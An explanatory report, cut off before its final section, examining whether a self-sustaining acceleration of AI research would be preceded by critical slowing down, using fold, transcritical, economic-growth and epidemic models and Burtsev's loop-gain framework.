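# Does AI takeoff have the kind of tipping point that critical slowing down detects?

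## Tipping points, critical slowing down and AI takeoff

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change in conditions moves a system into a very different state. For example, a lake can take up nutrients for a long time and stay clear, then suddenly turn green with algae. Such a system may look much the same right up to the threshold, but near many thresholds it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Physicists and ecologists call this critical slowing down. As recovery slows, ordinary measurements of the system fluctuate more (rising variance), and each one resembles the one before it more closely (rising autocorrelation). Researchers watch these two statistics for early warnings of shifts in climate, ecosystems and human health.

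AI research may also have a threshold. AI systems do a growing share of building better AI systems, and if that feedback became strong enough, AI progress could begin to speed up even without growth in staff or computing hardware. Governments and AI companies would benefit from a warning that this was about to happen. Critical slowing down could provide one only if it occurs before this kind of transition, and judging whether it does requires some theory from outside AI.

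### Equilibrium, disturbance and recovery

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024), a review of twenty years of research, uses a ball at the bottom of a bowl as its basic picture. Suppose the bowl is full of thick syrup, so that the ball creeps downhill without swinging from side to side. The bottom is a stable equilibrium because the ball returns after a disturbance pushes it a little way up the side. A hilltop is an unstable equilibrium because the slightest push sends a ball balanced there away for good. The steeper the sides of the bowl are near the bottom, the faster the ball returns.

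In symbols, let x be the state of the system and dx/dt = f(x) its rate of change. An equilibrium is a value of x at which f(x) = 0. Close to a stable equilibrium, a small displacement y obeys

dy/dt = −k·y, which gives y(t) = y(0)·exp(−kt),

where −k is the slope of f at the equilibrium. The number k is the recovery rate, and 1/k is the recovery time. If k is 2 per month, about 14% of a displacement remains after one month. If k is 0.2 per month, 82% remains.

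If the bowl's sides slowly flatten, the ball takes longer to return from the same push. In a real system, an outside condition changes the bowl's shape, such as the nutrient load of a lake or the rate at which boats harvest a fish stock. At some value of that condition, called a bifurcation, the equilibrium may disappear or turn from stable to unstable. In the cases that matter most here, the curvature at the bottom of the bowl reaches zero at exactly that value, so k also reaches zero and a displacement no longer dies out.

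### From slow recovery to rising variance and autocorrelation

C. Wissel's 1984 work introduced ecology to the idea that recovery times lengthen near thresholds, and climate scientists and ecologists began to treat this lengthening as a warning signal between 2003 and 2006. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a 2009 review in *Nature* by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, made the idea widely known. They argued that systems near a critical point behave alike whatever their details, so the collapse of an overfished population and an ancient shift in climate could have similar precursors. Dakos and colleagues searched for work on tipping points and early warnings and found eleven publications from 1960 to 2004 and 887 from 2004 to early 2023.

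The most direct way to measure k is to push the system and time its return. That is impractical for a climate or an ocean, but small shocks such as weather and chance births and deaths push natural systems anyway. Two short derivations connect those shocks to k.

Suppose random shocks of steady size s hit the system all the time, where s is scaled so that the shocks alone would add s² to the variance in each unit of time. Recovery works against them. Every displacement shrinks at rate k, so every squared displacement shrinks at rate 2k, and the variance V changes according to

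dV/dt = s² − 2kV.

The variance stops changing when the two terms balance, at V = s²/(2k). Halve the recovery rate and the variance doubles.

If measurements are taken one unit of time apart, each displacement is exp(−k) times the previous one, plus the effect of new, independent shocks. The correlation between successive measurements, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore exp(−k). As k falls to zero, this correlation rises to 1 and the variance grows without limit.

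*Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) lists both formulas in this continuous form. Scheffer and colleagues derived a version for shocks that arrive at regular intervals, in which the variance is s²/(1 − α²), where α is the autocorrelation. The two versions agree when shocks are small and frequent.

The variance depends on the shock size s as well as on k, so doubling s quadruples the variance even if the system loses no stability. The autocorrelation does not depend on s, so a rise in both is better evidence of slowing than a rise in variance alone. This is why researchers usually report them together.

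Scheffer and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulated fish population under random disturbance. At a maximum harvest rate of 1, far from collapse, the standard deviation of the population was 0.016 and the correlation between successive states was 0.76. At a rate of 2.6, close to collapse, they rose to 0.091 and 0.90.

### The fold and the transcritical bifurcation

Near a bifurcation, a change of variables reduces many complicated models to the same simple equation, called a normal form. Two normal forms recur in the debate about AI takeoff.

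A fold (also called a saddle-node bifurcation) is the standard model of a sudden collapse. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that most early work on the indicators assumed a fold, often without stating it. With a as the slowly changing condition, the equation is

dx/dt = a − x².

When a is positive there are two equilibria, a stable one at x = √a, like the bottom of a bowl, and an unstable one at x = −√a, like the top of a hill next to it. As a falls, the two approach each other. At a = 0 they meet and vanish, and for negative a no equilibrium remains to stop x from falling. A real system then moves to some distant state, as when a lake fills with algae.

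The slope of a − x² is −2x, so the recovery rate at the stable equilibrium is k = 2√a. As a falls from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.2, the variance rises from 0.25s² to 2.5s², and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.82.

A transcritical bifurcation is gentler. Its normal form is

dx/dt = a·x − x².

The equilibria are x = 0 and x = a. While a is negative, x = 0 is stable. When a passes through zero, the two equilibria meet and exchange stability, and the system then settles at x = a, which grows from zero as a increases. The start of an epidemic works this way. Below the threshold a few imported cases die out, and just above it the disease persists at a low level. The recovery rate is |a|, so it falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the threshold. The worked example in Scheffer and colleagues is of this transcritical kind, with a recovery rate proportional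 to the gap between the two equilibria.

The table gives both cases, calculated from the two normal forms and the two formulas above. The units of distance are arbitrary, so comparisons are useful only between rows for the same form.

| Distance of a from the threshold | Fold: k | Fold: variance | Fold: autocorrelation | Transcritical: k | Transcritical: variance | Transcritical: autocorrelation |
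|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25s² | 0.14 | 1 | 0.5s² | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5s² | 0.37 | 0.25 | 2s² | 0.78 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25s² | 0.67 | 0.04 | 12.5s² | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5s² | 0.82 | 0.01 | 50s² | 0.99 |

When a system is three quarters of the way to a fold, its recovery rate k has only halved, and the other half is lost in the last quarter. At the same point on the way to a transcritical bifurcation, k has fallen by three quarters. The shape of the decline can help distinguish the two. As a condition changes steadily, k falls in a straight line towards a transcritical bifurcation, whereas near a fold k² falls in a straight line.

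The formulas hold only while the fluctuations stay small compared with the distance to the unstable equilibrium. In the fold at a = 0.01, that distance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.6s, so s has to be well below 0.1. Larger shocks push the system past the unstable equilibrium before the bifurcation. The transcritical figures in the last row hold only for much smaller shocks.

A rise in the indicators therefore does not tell an observer how abrupt the coming change will be. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that in statistical physics, critical slowing down is a property of continuous transitions, in which the new state grows out of the old one. This is inconvenient for ecologists worried about collapse, but it means that AI takeoff could give this kind of warning without being a sudden leap.

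### What the indicators need

Four conditions have to hold before variance and autocorrelation can serve as a warning.

Critical slowing down requires a stable state before the transition, because the recovery rate is the rate at which a system returns to that state after a disturbance. A system in free growth has no such state. Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) state explicitly in *No warning for slow transitions* that the method assumes a system in some kind of equilibrium. This is the condition that AI progress most obviously has trouble meeting, since AI capability has risen for as long as anyone has measured it. Any equilibrium would have to be in some other quantity, such as the growth rate or the deviation from a trend.

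The condition that drives the system has to change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Otherwise the system lags behind its moving equilibrium, and its fluctuations reflect its past state rather than its current stability. Van der Bolt and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems, including an overharvested population and a lake, by slowing the systems' responses up to tenfold while keeping each record at 2,500 points. The slower the response, the more often the indicators failed to show a significant rise before the shift. Speeding up the driver had the same effect. Recovery also slows as the threshold nears, so a driver that was slow at first becomes fast relative to recovery by the end.

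Some tipping points also don't result from gradual change. Dakos and colleagues distinguish tipping at a bifurcation from tipping by noise, in which one unusually large shock pushes the system out of its stable state, and tipping by rate, in which conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up. There is little reason to expect a warning before tipping by noise, but rapid change can sometimes produce one. A large and permanent change in outside conditions can also shift a system before it approaches a threshold, which leaves nothing for the indicators to detect.

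The shocks have to keep a steady size and character. Growing shocks increase the variance and raise a false alarm, while shrinking shocks can hide a real loss of stability. A change in the timing of the shocks can also distort the autocorrelation, because shocks that come in runs make successive measurements resemble each other whatever the recovery rate is.

Finally, the data must cover enough recovery times. Van der Bolt and colleagues give the example of human balance, for which a 30-second record is ample because the body corrects its posture about three times a second, or some ninety times in the record. Several decades of ocean measurements may be too few. If a quantity in AI research took five months to recover from a disturbance, five years of data would contain twelve recovery times. Measuring more often does not help once the interval is much shorter than the recovery time. Analysts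 also have to remove long-term trends from the series first, and Boettiger and Hastings list further choices that can alter the result, such as the length of the moving window. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* reports a further problem with incomplete or irregular data.

Some ambiguity remains even when these conditions are met. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, treat abrupt shifts, bifurcations and critical slowing down as separate phenomena that only partly overlap. Some populations collapse at a bifurcation while their variance falls, and some systems slow down and recover on a smooth path without a bifurcation. Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin (2026), in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, note that oscillations can mask the usual signals.

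Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, found a source of false alarms in systems whose parts influence each other unequally, mostly in one direction. A small disturbance in such a system can grow for a while before it dies out, which raises both variance and autocorrelation far from any bifurcation. In AI research, hardware, algorithms and staff plausibly influence each other this unequally.

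### AI takeoff and the research loop

AI takeoff is the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the research that improves AI. Researchers define its boundaries differently, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes his 2018 definition of a slow takeoff as one in which economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term "intelligence explosion" for years of AI advances compressed into months or less.

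The research loop underlies all of these: better AI makes AI research more productive, which produces better AI. The loop can run while humans still do almost all the work, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, includes such cases. He also draws attention to the generation time, the time an improvement takes to go once round the loop, which includes testing a new method, training a model with it and putting that model to work on research.

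The feedback loop in which AI helps develop AI has already started. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic that Chan and colleagues cite, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with only broad direction from people in March 2026, and 26% by August.

Whether such a loop feeds on itself depends on its strength relative to the rising difficulty of further progress. This ratio is called the loop gain, or R, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines it precisely. The numerator is the extent to which a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, reduced by the part of the benefit lost in testing, training and deployment. The denominator is the rate at which new improvements become harder to find.

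The threshold is R = 1. If R is 0.5, an improvement of one unit leads to another half unit on the next trip round the loop, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. If R is 0.9, the total approaches ten. While R stays above 1, each round adds more than the last.

Loop gain is different from speed. More money and computing hardware can make AI progress fast while R stays below 1, and Burtsev shows that a loop that has just passed 1 may amplify so slowly that its effect looks like ordinary progress. When R is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress speeds up even without growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition from economic growth theory and estimate it roughly. Acceleration would sustain itself if a one-unit rise on a standard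 index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising.

Estimates for fully automated research are higher. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for a closely related ratio, also with a threshold of 1, but they warn that the historical data are thin and that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold the loop back. If both sets of estimates are roughly right, loop gain will pass 1 between today's partial automation and full automation.

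Researchers disagree about what kind of event that passage would be, and so whether AI research would recover more slowly from disturbances as it approached. If takeoff is a fold, bottlenecks hold research in a slow state until that state vanishes and progress shifts abruptly to a much faster one. If it is a transcritical transition, improvements die out below the threshold and multiply above it, as infections do at the start of an epidemic, and the recovery rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the threshold. If it is a growth threshold, AI progress has no equilibrium to return to, and growth begins to accelerate without critical slowing down beforehand. If it is a sudden jump, a breakthrough carries loop gain past 1 in a single step, so there is no gradual approach for the indicators to detect.

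## Two views of takeoff as a sudden switch: the fold and the jump

The pace of AI research would change abruptly under both the fold view and the jump view, but the early-warning indicators would rise beforehand only under the fold view.

### The escape from pre-industrial stagnation

Growth theory has the best-developed example of a slow steady state that vanishes. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) models how economies left thousands of years of near-stagnation. By one estimate the paper cites, average income in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500. The model explains the stagnation with a balancing force. The supply of land is fixed, so when better technology raised incomes, families had more children, each worker had less land, and incomes fell back. The same force worked in reverse after the Black Death, when the smaller population earned higher wages and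 then grew faster.

A feedback loop between schooling and technology eventually broke this balance. A larger population produces new ideas faster. Faster technological change makes schooling more valuable, because what children learn by watching their parents goes out of date. Educated people then improve technology faster still. But schooling takes parents' time, so they provide none when technological progress is below a certain rate.

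Galor and Weil trace what happens to this loop as the population slowly grows:

- With a small population there is one steady state, with slow progress and no schooling.
- With a medium-sized population a second stable state appears, with rapid progress and schooling. An unstable state separates the two. The economy stays in the slow state because it started there.
- With a large population, progress is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile even for parents who had none themselves. The slow state vanishes, and schooling and progress raise each other until the economy settles in the fast state.

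In AI research, the gradually growing quantity and quality of AI systems would play the role of population, and companies' effort to rebuild research around AI would play the role of schooling. Research would stay at its slow pace because problems would get harder and extra output from AI would mostly lengthen the queues for human review and scarce experimental compute. As AI improved, rebuilding research around it would become worthwhile. Progress would speed up, which would make further rebuilding worthwhile, and the slow state would vanish.

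The steady state in this model is a rate of progress, not a level of technology, so the model can apply to a field whose capability has always been improving.

The historical escape was sudden only when measured in the model's time steps, each of which is a human generation. Total output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820. If each cycle of the loop took months, the same transition would be far faster.

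History also fits the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, which Ord describes. In this model, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population over the last million years. Growth accelerates smoothly, and no steady state has to vanish. The industrial revolution therefore shows that a fold could explain a takeoff in growth, but it doesn't favour a fold over a growth threshold.

### Does the slow state weaken before it vanishes?

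The fold view predicts a warning only if recovery from small disturbances slows, and in Galor and Weil's model it does not. Suppose a disturbance gives some children a little schooling while the population is still below the critical size. If progress remains too slow to make schooling worthwhile, the next generation of parents again provides none, and the disturbance is completely gone after one generation. Recovery from a small disturbance stays this fast until the slow state vanishes, although the size of disturbance that the economy can absorb shrinks.

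A later version of the model allows a more exact check. Lagerlöf (2005), in *The Galor-Weil Model Revisited*, replaced the general functions with specific formulas in order to simulate the model. Let u be a child's total learning, m the amount that a child picks up at home without schooling, and c a quantity that rises with population. Lagerlöf's rule for schooling then becomes

next generation's u = √(c·u), or m if that is larger.

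While c is below m, the only steady state is u = m, with no schooling. Once c passes m, the only steady state is u = c, so schooling grows gradually from zero. No population size has both a stable slow state and a stable fast state.

The same rule gives the rate of recovery (this report's calculation, not Lagerlöf's). Just above the threshold, half of a small displacement remains after one generation. Below it, at most half remains, and small displacements vanish altogether. At an ordinary smooth fold, the fraction remaining would rise towards one.

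Lagerlöf's simulations do contain large fluctuations, but they fade as growth takes off. Before then, population rises until incomes approach subsistence, falls, and rises again. These cycles vanish if raising children takes enough of the parents' time, so falling variance is not a firm prediction either.

The model shows no slowing down because its parents provide no schooling at all below a break-even point. AI research probably has no such sharp cutoff. Companies can automate one task at a time, and each task has its own break-even point, so total automation should respond gradually to better AI. This would smooth out the corner in the model and could restore critical slowing down as a warning sign. But it would also weaken the response at any one moment, which makes a fold less likely, because two stable states can exist only if the response is strong enough for a small rise in automation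 to lead to a larger one.

### Hysteresis and the test it allows

A system with two stable states shows hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on its past as well as on current conditions. For example, a lake that has turned green may stay green until nutrients fall far below the level at which it turned.

Shen (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping*, applied this idea to AI explicitly. The model is

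dX/dt = F − a·X·(1 − pX)·(1 − qX),

where X stands for AI capability and F for outside pushes such as investment and compute. When the brackets are multiplied out, one term represents constraints on progress, one represents feedback and one represents eventual saturation. The table uses one of Shen's sets of values (a = 0.4, p = 2/3, q = 1/3). The steady states and recovery rates are calculated here from the equation.

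| Outside push F | Slow state X | Recovery rate of the slow state | Fast state X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 3.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 3.21 |
| 0.12 | none | none | 3.24 |

If F rises slowly, the system follows the slow state until that state disappears at F ≈ 0.115, then moves to the fast state. If F then returns to 0.10, X settles at 3.21 instead of returning to 0.39. The fast state exists even at F = 0 and disappears only when F falls below about −0.115, so outside forces would have to push against progress to end it.

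Shen offers the model as an analogy and does not fit it to data. The model gives capability itself a steady state, which suits AI less well than Galor and Weil's approach of giving the rate of progress one. Still, it illustrates both consequences of a smooth fold: the recovery rate falls before the change, and the change is hard to undo.

If the fold view is right, research should show hysteresis, which a company could test for. Suppose it let AI take over much of its research, saw progress speed up, and then withdrew some of that help, for instance by returning to an older model or limiting AI to fewer tasks. If research had passed through a fold, progress would stay fast until AI's help fell well below the level at which the speedup began. Otherwise, progress would slow along the same path by which it had sped up.

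The test has to measure the speed of research rather than the level of capability. Better algorithms remain after the AI that found them is gone, so capability would stay high whether or not there is hysteresis. Staff who had stopped doing the work themselves might also be slower than before, which could hide hysteresis.

There is little evidence that AI research has two stable speeds. In Burtsev's model, the loop gain passes smoothly through 1 at a single boundary. One factor in the loop gain is the fraction of the benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, so cutting that fraction lowers the loop gain immediately. AI's share of research at Anthropic has grown rapidly, which shows how quickly companies can hand work over to AI, but not whether the speed gained would last if the AI were withdrawn. Cunningham and colleagues list field experiments inside frontier labs among the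 work still to be done, and partially withdrawing AI would be a natural choice for one.

Setup costs are a plausible mechanism for two speeds. Automated testing, secure computers for AI agents and new ways of organising staff are expensive to set up but cheap to keep, and they pay for themselves only when AI can use them heavily. A company could therefore stay slow because it hasn't made the investment, while an otherwise identical company that has made it stays fast. Whether the effect is large enough to produce two stable speeds is unknown.

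Some researchers doubt that the slow state will vanish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "persistent bottleneck" position, in which fundamental constraints limit the pace of improvement however much AI contributes to research. In the fold model, conditions would move towards the bifurcation without reaching it. The indicators might then rise for a while and level off, with no takeoff.

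### Critical thresholds in society

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also describes critical thresholds, but in society rather than in AI takeoff. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have already weakened institutions. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient society might have survived the same attack.

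This resembles a system that approaches a fold until a shock tips it into a different state. Critical slowing down could in principle occur here, for example as increasingly slow recovery from financial shocks or disinformation campaigns. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and which early-warning signals would show that one is near.

However, this account has little bearing on takeoff. The quantity that changes is society's resilience, not the speed of AI research, and harms can accumulate without superintelligence or self-sustaining acceleration. Signs of declining resilience would therefore not indicate an approaching takeoff, and a takeoff could begin in a society that recovers well from shocks.

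### The missing ingredient

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. A page on the book's website, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, makes a case for sudden takeoff. It argues that AI may lack one capacity, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and may take off once a company supplies it. The page allows for a dozen candidates and leaves open which one matters.

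The main analogy is human evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans reached the moon. Perhaps several abilities each had to become good enough before general intelligence worked, and the last of them made the others far more useful.

The second analogy is nuclear fission. If each neutron in a lump of uranium leads to less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to more than one, the reaction runs away. Adding a little more uranium moves that average smoothly past one.

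These analogies support different conclusions. A missing ingredient could strengthen the research loop in one step, with no warning. In the fission example, the consequences are large but the multiplication factor rises smoothly, and disturbances take longer to die out as it approaches the threshold from below. Epidemics behave the same way near their threshold, so the fission analogy fits the transcritical view better than the jump view.

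### Three ways to leave a stable state

The difference between a fold and a jump is part of a wider classification of tipping points. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms.

**Bifurcation-induced tipping** is the gradual loss of a stable state, as in a fold, and is the kind that critical slowing down can precede.

**Noise-induced tipping** occurs when random shocks push a system out of a state that is still stable. Ritchie and Sieber (2016) note in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* that researchers dispute whether the indicators have any use in this case.

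**Rate-induced tipping** happens when the stable state moves faster than the system can follow. In the ball-and-bowl picture, the bowl keeps its shape but slides sideways, and if it slides too fast, the ball goes over the rim. This could happen in AI if tools improved faster than companies could adapt their testing and review.

Ritchie and Sieber's *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) simulated a system subject to random shocks, with its stable state moving at up to 94% of the critical speed. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the movement was fastest, and variance rose noticeably only afterwards. The shocks were most likely to tip the system about three recovery times later. The indicators gave a warning, but only after the most dangerous change in conditions.

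Shocks can also shorten the warning before a fold. In the fold equation dx/dt = a − x², the barrier that separates the stable state from escape has height (4/3)·a^(3/2). Kramers' formula, which Ritchie and Sieber use, gives the average wait for an escape as roughly (π/√a)·exp(barrier/D), where D is half the square of the shock size s. With D = 0.05, lowering a from 1 to 0.25 halves the recovery rate and doubles the variance, but it cuts the average wait from about a trillion time units to about 180, by this report's calculation. Even if AI research were approaching a fold, a lucky breakthrough could carry it over the barrier after only a modest rise in the indicators.

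The discovery of a missing ingredient doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. It comes at an unpredictable time, like noise, but unlike a passing shock it permanently changes the conditions for research. It is perhaps best described as a bifurcation that conditions cross in a single step.

A step of this kind gives no warning because the recovery rate depends only on the loop as it is before the discovery. Ignoring the delay in the loop, Burtsev's equations make the recovery rate proportional to 1 − R, where R is the loop gain. If R stays at 0.6 until a discovery raises it to 1.2, research recovers at 40% of its no-feedback rate up to the day of the discovery, just as it would if the discovery were never going to happen.

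### How smooth has progress been?

Critics of the jump view reply that AI has so far improved in many steps, none of which broke the trend. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that Paul Christiano thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but that AI will more likely become useful to AI research gradually. *If Anyone Builds It* itself accepts that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially over the last few years, according to measurements by the research organisation METR.

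More recent evidence is closer to the research loop itself. AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose over about sixteen months, and Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's effect on research productivity is still growing. These changes are fast, but they look more like the gradual spread of a technology than the arrival of a missing piece.

The history of AI also offers a partial test. The transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 that modern chatbots use, is a natural candidate for a missing ingredient, but *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that researchers can plot graphs on which it was no great improvement over its competitors. Model size offers a second test. The page's figures imply that the largest models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without setting off a takeoff. That growth equals between five and six successive enlargements by the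 factor that separates human from chimpanzee brains.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that nobody knows where the threshold lies, so past steps are weak evidence about the next one. Averages can also rise smoothly while particular AI abilities change suddenly. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's best score rose from 2% to 25% within three months in late 2024. The website's wider argument does not depend on a jump either, because according to the page, AI would be just as dangerous if it surpassed people slowly.

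The smooth record limits how large a surprise the indicators could miss. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 9% now against the 15% needed, imply a loop gain of about 0.6, so a discovery that started takeoff today would have to strengthen the loop by about two thirds in one step. If gradual progress first raised the loop gain to 0.95, an improvement of just over 5% would be enough. But by then the recovery rate in Burtsev's model would have fallen to about 5% of its value without feedback, so a discovery that then started takeoff would come after most of the slowing.

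## The view that takeoff is a transcritical transition, like the start of an epidemic

The transcritical view likens takeoff to the start of an epidemic, and epidemiologists have worked out how the early-warning indicators should behave before one.

### Chains of infection below the threshold

*Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) starts from the simplest model of a disease that cannot yet spread by itself. People catch it from an outside source, such as animals, at a steady rate h. Each infected person infects others at rate b and recovers at rate c, so one case leads to R = b/c new cases on average. While R is below 1, every imported case starts a chain of infections that eventually dies out, and the disease persists only because new cases keep arriving.

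The average number of cases, m, changes according to

dm/dt = h − (c − b)·m.

It settles at h/(c − b), and any excess above that level decays at the recovery rate, c − b. The autocorrelation over a time t is therefore exp(−(c − b)t).

The variance follows from the earlier formula V = s²/(2k). Each import, infection or recovery changes the number of cases by one at a random moment, so these events add variance at a rate equal to their total frequency, h + bm + cm. At the steady level this sum is 2hc/(c − b). Using it for s², and c − b for k, gives

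V = hc/(c − b)².

*Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) lists the same formulas in different symbols. The table gives their values for h = c = 1, with time in units of the average length of an infection.

| R | Mean cases | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
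| 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 0.95 |

When R rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance in the number of infected people rises 25-fold. Slower recovery, meaning that a chance cluster of cases takes longer to disappear, accounts for a factor of five, because chains of infection get longer as R rises. Larger shocks account for the other factor of five, because more infected people means more infections and recoveries at random moments.

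The standard deviation divided by the mean is √(c/h) at every value of R below 1, so an analyst who measured fluctuations as a percentage of the current level would see no warning. This matters for AI because researchers usually plot progress on logarithmic scales.

A nuclear reactor below criticality behaves similarly. The US Department of Energy handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) gives the reactor's steady neutron level as the strength of the neutron source multiplied by 1/(1 − k), where k here is the reactor's multiplication factor.

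Critical slowing down can therefore come before the start of self-sustaining growth as well as before a collapse. But observers can see it only if small shocks keep arriving. Below the epidemic threshold, for example, there would be no infections to fluctuate without imported cases.

### At the threshold and just above it

Widder and Kuehn (2018), in *Heterogeneous Population Dynamics and Scaling Laws near Epidemic Outbreaks*, give the full equation for a disease without lasting immunity. If I is the infected share of the population and η the rate at which each healthy person catches the disease from outside,

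dI/dt = b·I·(1 − I) + η·(1 − I) − c·I.

With no imported cases, an infected share of zero is stable until the reproduction number R reaches 1. Above 1, zero is unstable and the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 9% at R = 1.1 and 50% at R = 2. This matches the normal form of a transcritical bifurcation.

With imports there is only one equilibrium at every value of R, and it is always stable. The recovery rate falls near R = 1 but never reaches zero, so the imports that make the slowing visible also limit it. For example, if c = 1 and a population of 10,000 gets about one imported case per infectious period, then η = 0.0001. At R = 1 the equation gives a recovery rate of about 0.02, or a recovery time of about 50 infectious periods (calculated here).

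An outbreak can be abrupt even when the stable level of infection rises gradually past the threshold. *The statistics of epidemic transitions* (Drake, Brett and colleagues, 2019) points out that chains of infection can die out by chance even when R is above 1. In the simple model, a chain that starts with one case dies out with probability 1/R. At R = 1.1 that is 91%, so on average it takes eleven imported cases to start an outbreak that lasts. If R keeps rising in the meantime, the stable level of infection may be far above zero when the outbreak starts, so cases rise quickly. Similarly, AI research could cross its threshold some time before it visibly takes off.

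How well the indicators work on real outbreaks is a separate matter, since case reports are late and incomplete.

### Burtsev's model of the research loop

Burtsev's model applies the idea of a reproduction number to AI research. Its central variable, x, is AI's research capability, measured by how cheaply it can complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so x rises by about 0.69 each time the cost halves. Capability grows according to

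dx/dt = r·f(x)·exp(Φ).

Here r is the baseline rate of research progress, which depends on staff, money and compute. The factor f(x) shrinks as further progress becomes harder, and exp(Φ) is the boost that research gets from AI. Four quantities govern the feedback:

- Recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity that a small rise in AI capability would bring if nothing got in the way.
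- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is the proportional rate at which research productivity falls as capability rises.
- Delay, τ, is the generation time.

Loop gain is then R = χa/σ. With a gain of 3, closure of 0.5 and hardening of 2, for example, R is 0.75.

Closure differs from autonomy, because a lab where people review all of AI's work can still have high closure if the reviews are quick and good results reach the next model. Closure can also be low in a fully automated lab if most of the output fails testing.

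To see why R = 1 is the threshold, suppose that a lucky discovery puts research slightly ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. Call the lead y, and let v be the current speed of progress. Burtsev shows that a small lead changes according to

dy/dt = −vσ·y(t) + vχa·y(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead, because research that is ahead has already used up the easier ideas. The second adds to the lead after the delay, because more capable AI speeds up later research. If the delay is negligible, the lead dies out at rate vσ(1 − R). The recovery rate in the epidemic model, c − b, equals c(1 − R), so hardening corresponds to recovery from infection and feedback corresponds to transmission.

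The equilibrium in this equation is a lead of zero, so AI progress can have a recovery rate as long as the path changes slowly compared with the recovery.

With a delay, the solutions are exponentials exp(λt), where λ satisfies

λ + vσ = vχa·exp(−λτ).

Near the threshold the largest root is approximately

λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ).

The growth rate of a lead is negative below R = 1 and rises smoothly through zero to become positive above it. The delay does not move this threshold, but it slows both recovery and growth near it. With vσ = 1 per year and a delay of half a year, a lead at R = 0.9 has a recovery time of about 14 years, compared with 10 years without the delay. At R = 1.1, a lead grows by only about 6.5% a year.

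More staff and compute raise v, which scales both terms equally, but amplification still has a speed limit because a lead can grow at most R-fold per trip round the loop. At R = 1.1 and a half-year delay, a lead can grow at most 21% a year.

Burtsev does not test variance or autocorrelation, and the model contains no random shocks. If steady shocks are added to the version without delay, the earlier formulas give the lead a variance of s²/(2vσ(1 − R)) and an autocorrelation over a time t of exp(−vσ(1 − R)t). From R = 0.5 to R = 0.9 the variance would rise fivefold, much less than the 25-fold rise in the epidemic model, because the shocks would not grow with the lead. The formulas also hold v fixed, but growing inputs would speed up recovery and could hide some of the slowing.

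### Four scenarios

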